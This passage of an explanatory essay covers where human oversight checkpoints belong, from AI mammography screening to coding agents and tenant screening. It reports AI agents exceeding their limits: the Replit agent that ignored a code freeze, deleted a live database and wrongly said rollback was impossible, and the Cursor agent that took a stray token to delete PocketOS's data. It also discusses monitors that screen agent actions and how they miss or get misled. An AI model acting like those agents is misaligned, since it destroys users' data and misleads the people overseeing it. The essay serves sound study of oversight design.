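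Breaking even would still leave some women worse off. At 30%, because of the new system, about 39 women would have their cancers found and 30 others would have theirs missed. Public health programmes often accept such trade-offs, but the 30 women could fairly complain if the programme had told them the change was harmless.

### Why missed cancers stay hidden

Further tests reveal a false alarm, but nobody orders them when a cancer is missed. If two radiologists read the image, a disagreement between them prompts a closer look. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman whose mammogram looked normal to the first radiologist and suspicious to the second. A further review led to her recall, and she had cancer in situ. The AI model in that study would not have recalled her, and its prediction would have counted as certain, so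 under automatic clearing she would have received a normal result.

She would also have had no reason to question it, because a normal mammogram is the result she was hoping for. A rejected job applicant or a patient whose insurer refuses to pay at least knows that a decision went against her.

The cancer may then take months or years to appear. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers, includes 18 interval cancers that were found a median of 239 days after a normal screening. Doctors found half of them on extra MRI scans for women at high risk. Most women do not have these scans, so their cancers would probably take longer to find.

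Even then, it is hard to say whether the software was at fault. In the Norwegian simulation, 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers were among the 70% of examinations that the program would have cleared, but two radiologists had already cleared all 625. Someone has to re-examine the old image to judge whether a reader should have noticed anything. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in about 20 to 30% of interval cancers.

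### Checking what the software cleared

A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images, as an employer can with rejected applications, but cancers are so rare that this check would take much longer to give an answer. Suppose the software clears 70,000 examinations a year and misses cancers at the Norwegian rate, about 10 or 11 a year. Double reading a random 5% of the cleared examinations would take 7,000 readings a year and find one of those cancers every two years on average. If the software began missing three times as many, radiologists would find between one and two a year in the sample, and the programme might need several years to be sure that anything had changed.

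The sample would reveal a serious fault much sooner. If the program cleared images regardless of what they showed, the 3,500 examinations in the sample would include about 20 cancers.

Staff can also watch how many images the program flags, which takes almost no effort and gives results within days. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites. The new images differed enough from the older ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. New X-ray equipment or an update to its software can also make a reset necessary.

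Cancer registries give the most complete count because they also record cancers that no reader would have noticed, but they are slow. The last woman joined MASAI in December 2022, and the results on interval cancers came out more than three years later. By then most of the women were due for at least one more screening. Registry data can show that a programme's threshold was wrong, but too late for the women screened in the meantime.

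A different safeguard uses the software to check the radiologists. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested this on 10,889 women in Aberdeen. Two radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If they decided against a recall but the software flagged the mammogram, other readers reviewed the case with the software's result. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. This check comes at the last step, and it works because the readers can still recall the woman.

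That arrangement adds about 6% to the workload, so De Vries and colleagues also simulated a version in which the software replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall the patient. Combined with the extra check, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than standard reading and reduced the workload by up to 31%. At least one person would still have looked at every image.

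The Aberdeen study also shows why the default for unprocessed images matters. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of those eligible for the study, from reaching the AI. The women came to no harm from this, because two radiologists were reading every mammogram anyway. A programme with automatic clearing must send any image without a score to a person and not file it as normal.

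### Whether readers should see the AI result first

When radiologists read an image, the software can still influence what they notice. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from almost 80% to below 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Real screening software does not make errors in this pattern, so the experiment is better evidence that automation bias affects experts than of how much harm it does in practice.

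AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study that used a commercial program's real mistakes. Ten readers reviewed 60 cases without AI, then again with it six weeks later. In the cases where the program had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also examined those images slightly less. When the program raised false alarms, the readers became better at dismissing those cases. This was a pilot with only 14 missed cancers, but the drop in sensitivity was large enough to take seriously.

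It suggests that a missing mark is more dangerous than a wrong one. That is a concern when the program decides how many people read each image, because a low-risk image gets only one reader. She is the only safeguard against a cancer the program underrated, and she knows the program gave the image a low score. If she relaxes, the image gets little more scrutiny than if the program had cleared it.

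One remedy is for readers to form their own view first. Radiologists in the MASAI trial did this only in part, because they saw the risk score from the start but read the image before switching on the AI's marks. The Aberdeen researchers withheld the AI result until the two readers had made their decision. In a 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers and others, readers may have searched as usual before turning to the areas the AI had marked, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). AI did not significantly change their sensitivity, specificity or reading time.

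Radiologists who read a mammogram before seeing the software's advice can still be misled by it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment designed to separate two risks. A radiologist who sees the advice first may follow it without looking properly, and one who sees it afterwards may abandon a correct answer. The second error is at least visible, because the screening programme has a record of the radiologist's initial judgement.

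In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers after either an AI or another radiologist. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, apparently because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

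It seems sensible to show radiologists the AI result only after they have recorded their own assessment, although the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Hiding the score may not be enough, since MASAI put examinations for single and double reading on separate lists, and a radiologist could have guessed an image's risk from its list. A programme could avoid this by mixing both kinds on one list.

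### When one reader is enough

MASAI is good evidence that more human review does not always make a process safer, despite what cases such as HMRC's might suggest. The AI group had about 48,000 fewer readings than the other group, with more cancers found and almost the same number of unnecessary recalls. De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds per reading, which makes the difference about 800 hours of radiologists' time. Using those hours for second readings of low-risk images would have been hard to justify if radiologists could have used them to see women with suspicious results sooner.

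HMRC also moved a check to handle more cases, but it did not test the new process first. The Swedish researchers compared the two arrangements, counted both missed cancers and false alarms, and set a limit on interval cancers in advance. They also planned a safety analysis after 80,000 women had joined, and could have stopped the trial if the AI group had done badly. A benefits agency or an insurer could run a similar trial before removing a reviewer.

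The result applies to one version of one program, used with one make of X-ray machine by 16 radiologists at a single hospital unit. It also concerns the second reader, not the last one. Lång and colleagues report that in earlier studies of the same program, 87 to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that was also true in MASAI, radiologists reading alone found between 34 and 44 of the AI group's 338 cancers among images with lower scores. A screening programme that automatically cleared all lower-scoring images would have given these women a normal result.

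## AI agents: approving an action before it runs

An AI agent changes things while it works, so by the time someone reviews an hour-long task, it may have already sent 200 emails or deleted a database. A mammogram, by contrast, stays on file, so another radiologist can read it a week later and still change the result. With an agent, it is safer to catch a mistake before the action runs, but agents take so many actions that people soon stop reading the approval requests.

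### Between the request and the final report

A chatbot only produces text, but an agent can also use tools, which are functions that let it read files, run commands, operate a website or send messages. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perception, when it gathers information about the state of the computer, decision, when it chooses an action, and execution, when it carries the action out. The agent then looks at the result and starts again. A misunderstanding that would produce a wrong sentence in a chat can therefore lead an agent to delete a file or transfer money.

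Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to deal with late orders. It reads the order list, drafts an apology, sends it to 200 customers, refunds three of them, deletes the spreadsheet it worked from, and then reports that it has finished. If it misread a column and wrote to the wrong customers, the owner will read the report too late to stop the emails. She may not learn of the mistake at all, because the report can contain the same error.

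For this reason, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) argue in *Agent-Native Applications* that oversight has to cover intermediate steps, such as tool calls and data access, as well as the final output.

The kind of action also affects what a person can check. According to Chen and colleagues, a single command can do the work of many mouse clicks and is often easier to log, but a mistake in it can do more damage. A click that confirms a deletion can do just as much damage. The screen may also change between when the agent reads it and when it clicks.

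### Which actions a person can undo

| Action | When it takes effect | Whether someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a message | Not until someone sends it | Yes, by discarding the draft |
| Editing a file with version history | Immediately | Usually, by restoring the old version |
| Sending a message | Immediately | Rarely, because the recipient may have read it |
| Paying | When the money arrives | Only if the recipient or a bank returns the money |
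| Deleting | Immediately, or after a set delay | Only if a copy survives somewhere |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common irreversible actions are. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classified the calls and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the 73% figure is an upper limit. Some of the actions were probably tests with no real consequences.

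Even if irreversible actions are rare, a long task gives them many chances to occur. If they were spread evenly, the chance that a task with 100 actions included at least one would be

*1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%*

They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as writing to customers, so the real share of tasks is likely lower.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app on Replit, where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that on 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, and that the next day he reported that the agent had deleted his live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

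Lemkin had declared a "code freeze", a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in his conversation with the agent. Nothing in Replit's system blocked the agent from running a command on the database or made it wait for his approval. He found out after the deletion, so he could not stop it.

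He also did not know that the test and live versions of his app shared one database. Software companies normally use separate databases so that mistakes during development cannot affect customers. If Replit had done this, the live records would have been safe even if the agent had ignored every instruction.

Lemkin then nearly gave up on data he could still recover. The agent wrote that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's quick-start guide, a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback, and by 19 July he had his data back. He told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge a statement like the agent's instead of relying on it.

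The saved state meant that the deletion could still be undone long after it happened, but only by a user who knew the saved state existed. Rolling back also loses every change made after that state was saved. Neon, which supplies the databases, explains that a rollback returns the code and the data to the same moment so that they still match.

Replit responded by separating the databases, and its documentation now states that the published app uses one and the editor uses another. Replit also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that they still would not enforce a code freeze.

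### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, had more chances to stop his agent. He published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his blog, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases and records what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had switched to a new computer and left that file on the old one.

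| Time (approximate) | What happened | What Grigorev could see | What he could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, 10 pm | Without the state file, Terraform began to rebuild everything from scratch | A long list of new resources | Stop it, which he did after it had created some duplicates |
| Before 11 pm | The agent deleted duplicates, then loaded the old state file, which listed the live course platform | Messages about duplicates, but he missed the change of file | Stop the cleanup and check the file |
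| Just before 11 pm | The agent proposed to delete everything through Terraform | The command and a plausible reason | Refuse, but he let it run |
| 11 pm | Terraform deleted the platform, its database and the backups | The course website was down | Ask Amazon for help |
| 27 February, 12:30 am | Amazon's staff found a backup | Nothing in his own account | Wait |
| 10 pm | Amazon had restored the backup | All the homework submissions | Reopen the platform |

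Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev caught the first error because a long list of new resources was obviously wrong for a site that already existed. He missed the second because the agent's reasoning seemed sound. It wrote that since Terraform had created the resources, deleting them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". That was true of the duplicates, but the state file now also described the live platform.

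He could have stopped the command but did not know what it would delete. Terraform normally lists the resources it is about to delete and waits for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. A list that included the course database would have given him a much better chance of realizing it would be deleted than the agent's one-sentence explanation did.

The easiest chance to limit the damage came earlier, when the agent advised him to keep the two websites in separate setups. He declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. With separate setups, the mistake would probably have destroyed only the new site.

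Grigorev believed that nightly backups protected him, but the same command deleted them. Amazon had a copy that he could not see, and restoring it took about a day. He now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, and a program tests the backup every night by restoring a copy of the database. He also reviews every plan himself and runs destructive commands by hand.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have interrupted it. The company's founder described the incident in a post about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, running in the programming tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when its login details failed. It found an access token,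 a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at the hosting company Railway.

Railway already had a safeguard against this. When a customer deleted a volume on its website, the data remained recoverable for 48 hours. But the agent sent its command through the programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway knew about the difference. After another customer lost a volume through the same interface on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, that the 48-hour period covered only the website.

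Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data. Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, although PocketOS could no longer see its own backups. The recovery came too late for the rental firms that used PocketOS. PocketOS had already restored a three-month-old copy, and the firms had spent Saturday serving customers whose bookings they could not find.

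Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions through the programming interface, as Tom's Hardware also reported. This delays the point of no return by two days, whether a person or an AI agent sends the command. An app can still lose access to its data as soon as the deletion starts, so the point of effect has not moved. Customers also have to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes because his customers use the database constantly, but a company might not notice that an archive of old invoices was gone until the end of the tax year.

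### Six ways to limit the damage

| Control | When it works | What it handles well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Before the task starts | A wrong approach | The agent may depart from the plan, or the error may be in a detail |
| Confirmation of each step | Just before an action | A visibly wrong command | Frequent requests, which may not show what the action will affect |
| Interruption | While the agent works | A long task that is going wrong | It is too slow for a single quick action |
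| Sandbox | Throughout the task | Damage outside the permitted area | Everything inside the area is exposed, and a stray password may lead out of it |
| Delayed execution | After the command, before it becomes permanent | Deletions, payments and emails | Someone has to notice in time |
| Undo | After the action | Edits and deletions with a surviving copy | It cannot recall a message that someone has read |

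A sandbox is a restricted environment in which an agent can reach only certain files and services. Separate databases would have provided a similar restriction for Lemkin. But an agent can still reach systems outside the sandbox if passwords or tokens for them are stored inside it. At PocketOS, the agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but the token gave it access to the live one. Crane thought the token could only manage web addresses. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but had not made the choice obvious.

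Interruption suits tasks that take many steps. A stop function, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, let Grigorev halt the first error partway through, but it would not have helped Crane. Delaying execution gives a person time to intervene even when the action itself is instantaneous, as when a bank holds a suspicious payment. An email program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, which would cause the shop owner almost no inconvenience and might spare her from having to make 200 apologies.

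The sandbox, the delay and the backup also have an advantage over approval requests, because none of them requires a person to be alert when the agent makes its mistake.

### Approval fatigue

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes much of this to approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

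The approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they pay more attention to plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

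Anthropic ran the same commands through a program that screens an agent's actions, and the program blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers blocked only six commands that the program had allowed, so having a person check every command as well as the program would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

The testers had little reason to be careful because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. People protecting their own data would probably do better. The test commands were also visibly dangerous, which makes them easier for a program to catch. Grigorev's command was harder to judge because it was dangerous only when run with the wrong state file.

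Many users avoid approval requests. About half of those who run Claude Code from the command line have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option saves time, but the user approves later commands before seeing them.

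### Letting software screen the requests

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans use the screening program by default. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks an action, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Edits inside the user's project skip the screening because the user can inspect them in the version history.

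OpenAI has a similar system, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 went beyond it, and a separate agent reviewed them.
- The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven.
- After four of the seven rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue. In the other three cases it stopped and asked the user.

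A person spending one minute on each request would need 12 hours to review all 720, but only three minutes to review the last three. The figures do not show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewing agent caught about 90% of the actions that went further than the user had intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have found ways to mislead the agent and that it does not guarantee security.

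Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The screening program missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It could have made the same mistake with Grigorev's deletion, because he had asked the agent to delete something.

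Evidence from real sessions also favours the programs, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since people get more done with fewer interruptions. It still recommends that users review an agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

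### The argument that oversight wears out the overseer

Fewer approval requests would ease reviewers' fatigue, but may not prevent a slower decline in their ability to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising automation erodes the abilities it requires.

In Mitchell and colleagues' account, users have to get the work done and also judge whether the agent is doing it safely. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as trusting the plan as a guide to what the agent will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise an unusual mistake. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more capable machine leaves its operator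 less prepared for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train later models on users' approvals, so careless approvals could train those models to take actions that users should have rejected.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' attention faded within a single session, which supports the first part of the argument. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from early studies of people who write with AI, and there are few long-term studies of people who supervise agents.

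Data on experienced users fit the argument only partly. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That may be right, but the number of interruptions does not show whether they came at the right moments, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

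Mitchell and colleagues want developers to slow users down at chosen points and to design screens that help users regain an overview. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to notice fatigue, and keep them practising the underlying work. Automatic screening can work against these aims. Someone asked to approve only three of 10,000 actions has time to read each request, but may not know what the agent has been doing. The request therefore has to include the missing context, such as what the action will change and whether anyone can reverse it.

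Neither side's evidence supports asking a person to approve every action. Anthropic opposes rules that would require this, because such rules would slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

### Code review: a late check that comes in time

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on. The change doesn't affect the product until someone merges it into the main version, so a reviewer can take two days and then reject it without any effect on customers. This review is the final stage, but it still happens before the change takes effect. If a bad change gets through, the team can usually use the version history to revert it.

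However, the check covers only what the agent proposes. Code review would not have helped Lemkin, because the agent deleted his records by running a command while still working on the app.

Agents also produce more code than people can easily review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Staff roughly reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not reached the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

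The share of changes that the company later reverted did not rise, nor did the share that needed fixing after the merge. But each reviewer now handled about twice as many pull requests, and people increasingly approved them without comment. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did.

The result is encouraging, but there are several things that a reversion rate misses. It counts only mistakes that someone noticed and chose to reverse. A security hole may stay hidden for years, and code that works but that nobody understands will not show up at all until someone has to change it. Recent changes have also had less time to cause trouble. And a steady rate still means more failures when output doubles:

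*1,000 changes × 2% = 20 reverted*

*2,000 changes × 2% = 40 reverted*

(The 2% is invented.) The steady rate also can't show how much the human reviewers contributed. AI-written code may have been good enough to need less checking, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. The company paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged staff to experiment, so He and colleagues regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

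Some AI-written changes get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor instead of by pull request, so a few very productive people probably account for much of it. Someone still has to merge their changes, but that may be the same person whose agent wrote them.

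## How to place a checkpoint, and the limits of human review

To find where a check belongs, a designer can write the pipeline out as a timetable before deciding who reviews what. Every step gets a row, including steps that nobody thinks of as decisions, such as sorting a list. For each step, the designer records:

- whom it excludes;
- which outcomes are still open to them;
- when the consequences begin;
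- what happens if nobody intervenes;
- who, if anyone, sees the excluded cases;
- how long it takes to put a mistake right, counted until the person has the money, the job or the treatment.

It also helps to write down who is responsible for each step. Gaube and colleagues tried a similar template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight, so each might leave it to the other.

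### Letting a flat in two days

American landlords often buy a background report on each applicant from a screening company. *Consumer Snapshot* (2022), from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, counts about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening between January 2019 and September 2022. Some 17,200 of them concerned incorrect information. The complaints show how errors arise, though not how common errors are. Some companies match records by first and last name only, so a stranger's eviction can appear on an applicant's report.

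Suppose a letting agency advertises a flat on Monday morning, wants a signed lease by Wednesday, and gets 60 applications.

| Time | Step | Whom it excludes | What is still open to them | Who sees them | Time to put a mistake right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 6 pm | Software orders reports and removes anyone with an eviction record | 12 people | A viewing and the flat | Nobody | Minutes, once someone notices |
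| Tuesday, 9 am | The agent invites the 12 highest scorers | 36 people | A viewing and the flat | The agent, if she scrolls down | Minutes, once someone notices |
| Tuesday, 4:30 pm | The last viewing starts | Anyone not invited | The flat, if the landlord agrees to wait | Nobody | About a day |
| Wednesday, 10 am | The landlord chooses and the tenant signs | 11 people | Another flat | The landlord | Too late for this flat |
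| Wednesday, 4 pm | The agency sends refusals | Nobody further | A correct report for the next application | The applicants | Up to 30 days |

Anyone the software removes stays out by default. The removal starts to harm them at 4:30 pm on Tuesday, when the last viewing begins without them, and nobody can undo it after the tenant signs on Wednesday morning.

One of the 12 is a nurse whose report shows another woman's eviction. She learns of the error six hours after the agency has let the flat. She can dispute the record, but the screening company may take 30 days to answer, and the CFPB concludes that settling a dispute within a typical housing search is "nearly impossible".

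The agency finds the latest useful checkpoint by counting back from the last viewing. Applicants need two hours' notice. Before that, the agent needs half an hour to read their evidence, they need five hours to see her message and send their evidence, and she needs an hour to go through the 12 reports and write to applicants.

*4:30 pm − (2 + ½ + 5 + 1 hours) = 8 am on Tuesday*

The agency opens at nine. Even if the agent begins checking as soon as she arrives, she starts an hour too late, although her part of the work takes only an hour and a half.

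The deadline also depends on the type of mistake. If a report gives a different date of birth from the application, the agent can correct the mistake without asking anyone, and she can start as late as 1:30 pm. But if the company matched by name only, there may be no date of birth to compare. If the agency insists on a corrected report from the company, no checkpoint within the two days is early enough. The agency would have to accept other evidence, such as a printout from the court.

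### Four ways to change the timetable

**The check could happen earlier.** At 6 pm on Monday, the software could send the 12 applicants the records it found and ask for a reply by 2 pm on Tuesday, which would give them 20 hours to answer instead of five. Similarly, American employers must already give an applicant a copy of the report before they make a final decision based on it. Landlords only have to tell the applicant afterwards.

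The agency could **delay the effect** of a decision by keeping two viewing places for Wednesday morning and having the tenant sign on Thursday. At a rent of $1,800 a month, an extra empty day costs the landlord about $60, though he might also lose a good tenant to another flat.

The landlord could **change the default** so that applicants with an eviction record stay in the running until someone confirms that the record is theirs. If the agent is ill on Tuesday, the nurse would then still compete on her score like everyone else. The landlord would take on more risk, since an unchecked record might be correct.

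**The agency could narrow what the system may do.** For example, it could bar the software from removing anyone over a record matched by name only. This works even if nobody is at a desk at 8 am. However, Baum and Laux count limits set in advance as oversight only if someone can revise them after seeing how the system behaves.

Narrowing is usually the best choice if the designer can describe the harmful action beforehand, as with an agent that should never reach a live database. Moving a check earlier makes sense if the evidence already exists, as with HMRC's employment records. A delay suits cases where waiting does little harm, such as most suspicious bank payments, and a new default helps where going unanswered hurts the person, as with requests for medical treatment. The letting agency should probably narrow the rule and send the Monday message, since both take almost no effort, and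 delay the signing only if a dispute is still open on Tuesday afternoon.

### Planted errors

A checkpoint that seems well timed may still fail in use. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can establish that an override button exists, but finding out whether people press it at the right moments takes an experiment.

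The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommended one such experiment in its 2025 analysis. In security screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection adds fictional dangerous items to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells the operator at once whether she caught them. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool from May 2026, the EDPS extends the idea to automated decisions. It asks institutions to plant anomalies regularly, where this would harm no one, and to record how accurately and quickly operators respond.

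Where the tester plants the error matters as much as how realistic it is. Putting a wrong eviction record into a file on the agent's desk tests only the agent. The letting agency can test the whole pipeline by entering a fictional applicant before the software runs on Monday evening. If the software removes that applicant before anyone opens the file, the agency knows that its checkpoint is in the wrong place.

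A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the agent catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If the planted errors are obvious, the result will also overstate her ability.

Asking reviewers how sure they are and logging what they do are not good substitutes for testing whether they catch defects, though both are easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people supervising AI agents, participants ran tests and inspected results but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

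### Override rates and reaction times

Many organisations count how often reviewers overrule the system. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judge.

The override rate alone can't show whether human review is working. Suppose two officers each override five results in 100. One corrects five mistakes, while the other corrects one and turns four correct results into wrong ones. Managers can also keep the rate low. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, staff had formal permission to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

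A high override rate in one group of cases also doesn't prove that the system is worse there. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) points out that experts examine high-stakes cases more closely, so they may override more of them even if the system is equally good at high-stakes and other cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with the reasons given, the time spent and a qualitative review of cases. Setting reviewers a target for overrides would be a mistake, because they could meet it by changing results at random.

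The EDPS checklist asks for operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide answers that come too late. If nine applicants wait two hours and the tenth waits 12, the average is three hours, well within the agency's day, but the tenth applicant has still lost the flat. The agency should count how many corrections arrive before the deadline, and time each one from when the mistake occurs rather than when the agent opens the file.

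### Following a correction to the person

A reviewer can correct a record without helping the applicant. The CFPB quotes a renter whose screening company removed a false entry, then put it back weeks later when it was time to move in. Correcting one company's file leaves the same error in other companies' files. The agency could follow up on ten corrections a month by asking each applicant whether an invitation arrived in time and checking a few weeks later that the error has not returned.

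Reviewers also need to know the correct answer. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI learning assistant for a statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

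After six weeks, the tutors' main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect, and for the most part they had none. Tutors read conversations only after students had received their answers. The research team used the tutors' comments only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer wanted to judge the comments' quality before they affected students.

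Faas and colleagues then improved the tutors' screens. A filter for choosing conversations made the work less monotonous, and a page for sharing examples gave the tutors a sense of community, but they still doubted their impact. The tutors also judged similar conversations in opposite ways and asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can provide one, because somebody in charge has to decide what the assistant should do. The study covered only eight tutors at one university, so it cannot show how common these problems are, but any office whose reviewers write comments into a database could easily have them too.

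### The case for reviewing late

Early review usually takes longer because there are more cases. At ten minutes each, the agent would need ten hours to read all 60 applications, but only two hours to read those of the 12 people who view the flat. She would also know less, because on Monday evening she has a form and a report, while by Tuesday afternoon she may also have a court document and have met the applicant.

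These are good reasons to look for the latest useful checkpoint rather than the earliest possible one. If nothing happens to a person while the evidence builds up, as with a proposed code change, a late review is better informed. Late review is also the only way to find earlier reviewers' mistakes. Even once the outcome can no longer be changed, it can lead to back pay or a better rule for the next applicant.

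Early review can also be selective. The agent's check on Tuesday morning covers only the 12 removals and takes an hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests matching the type of oversight to the stakes. A person would approve each case that exceeds a certain value or involves vulnerable people, and monitor the rest in aggregate. Aggregate monitoring works for large numbers of cases but reveals harm to individuals late.

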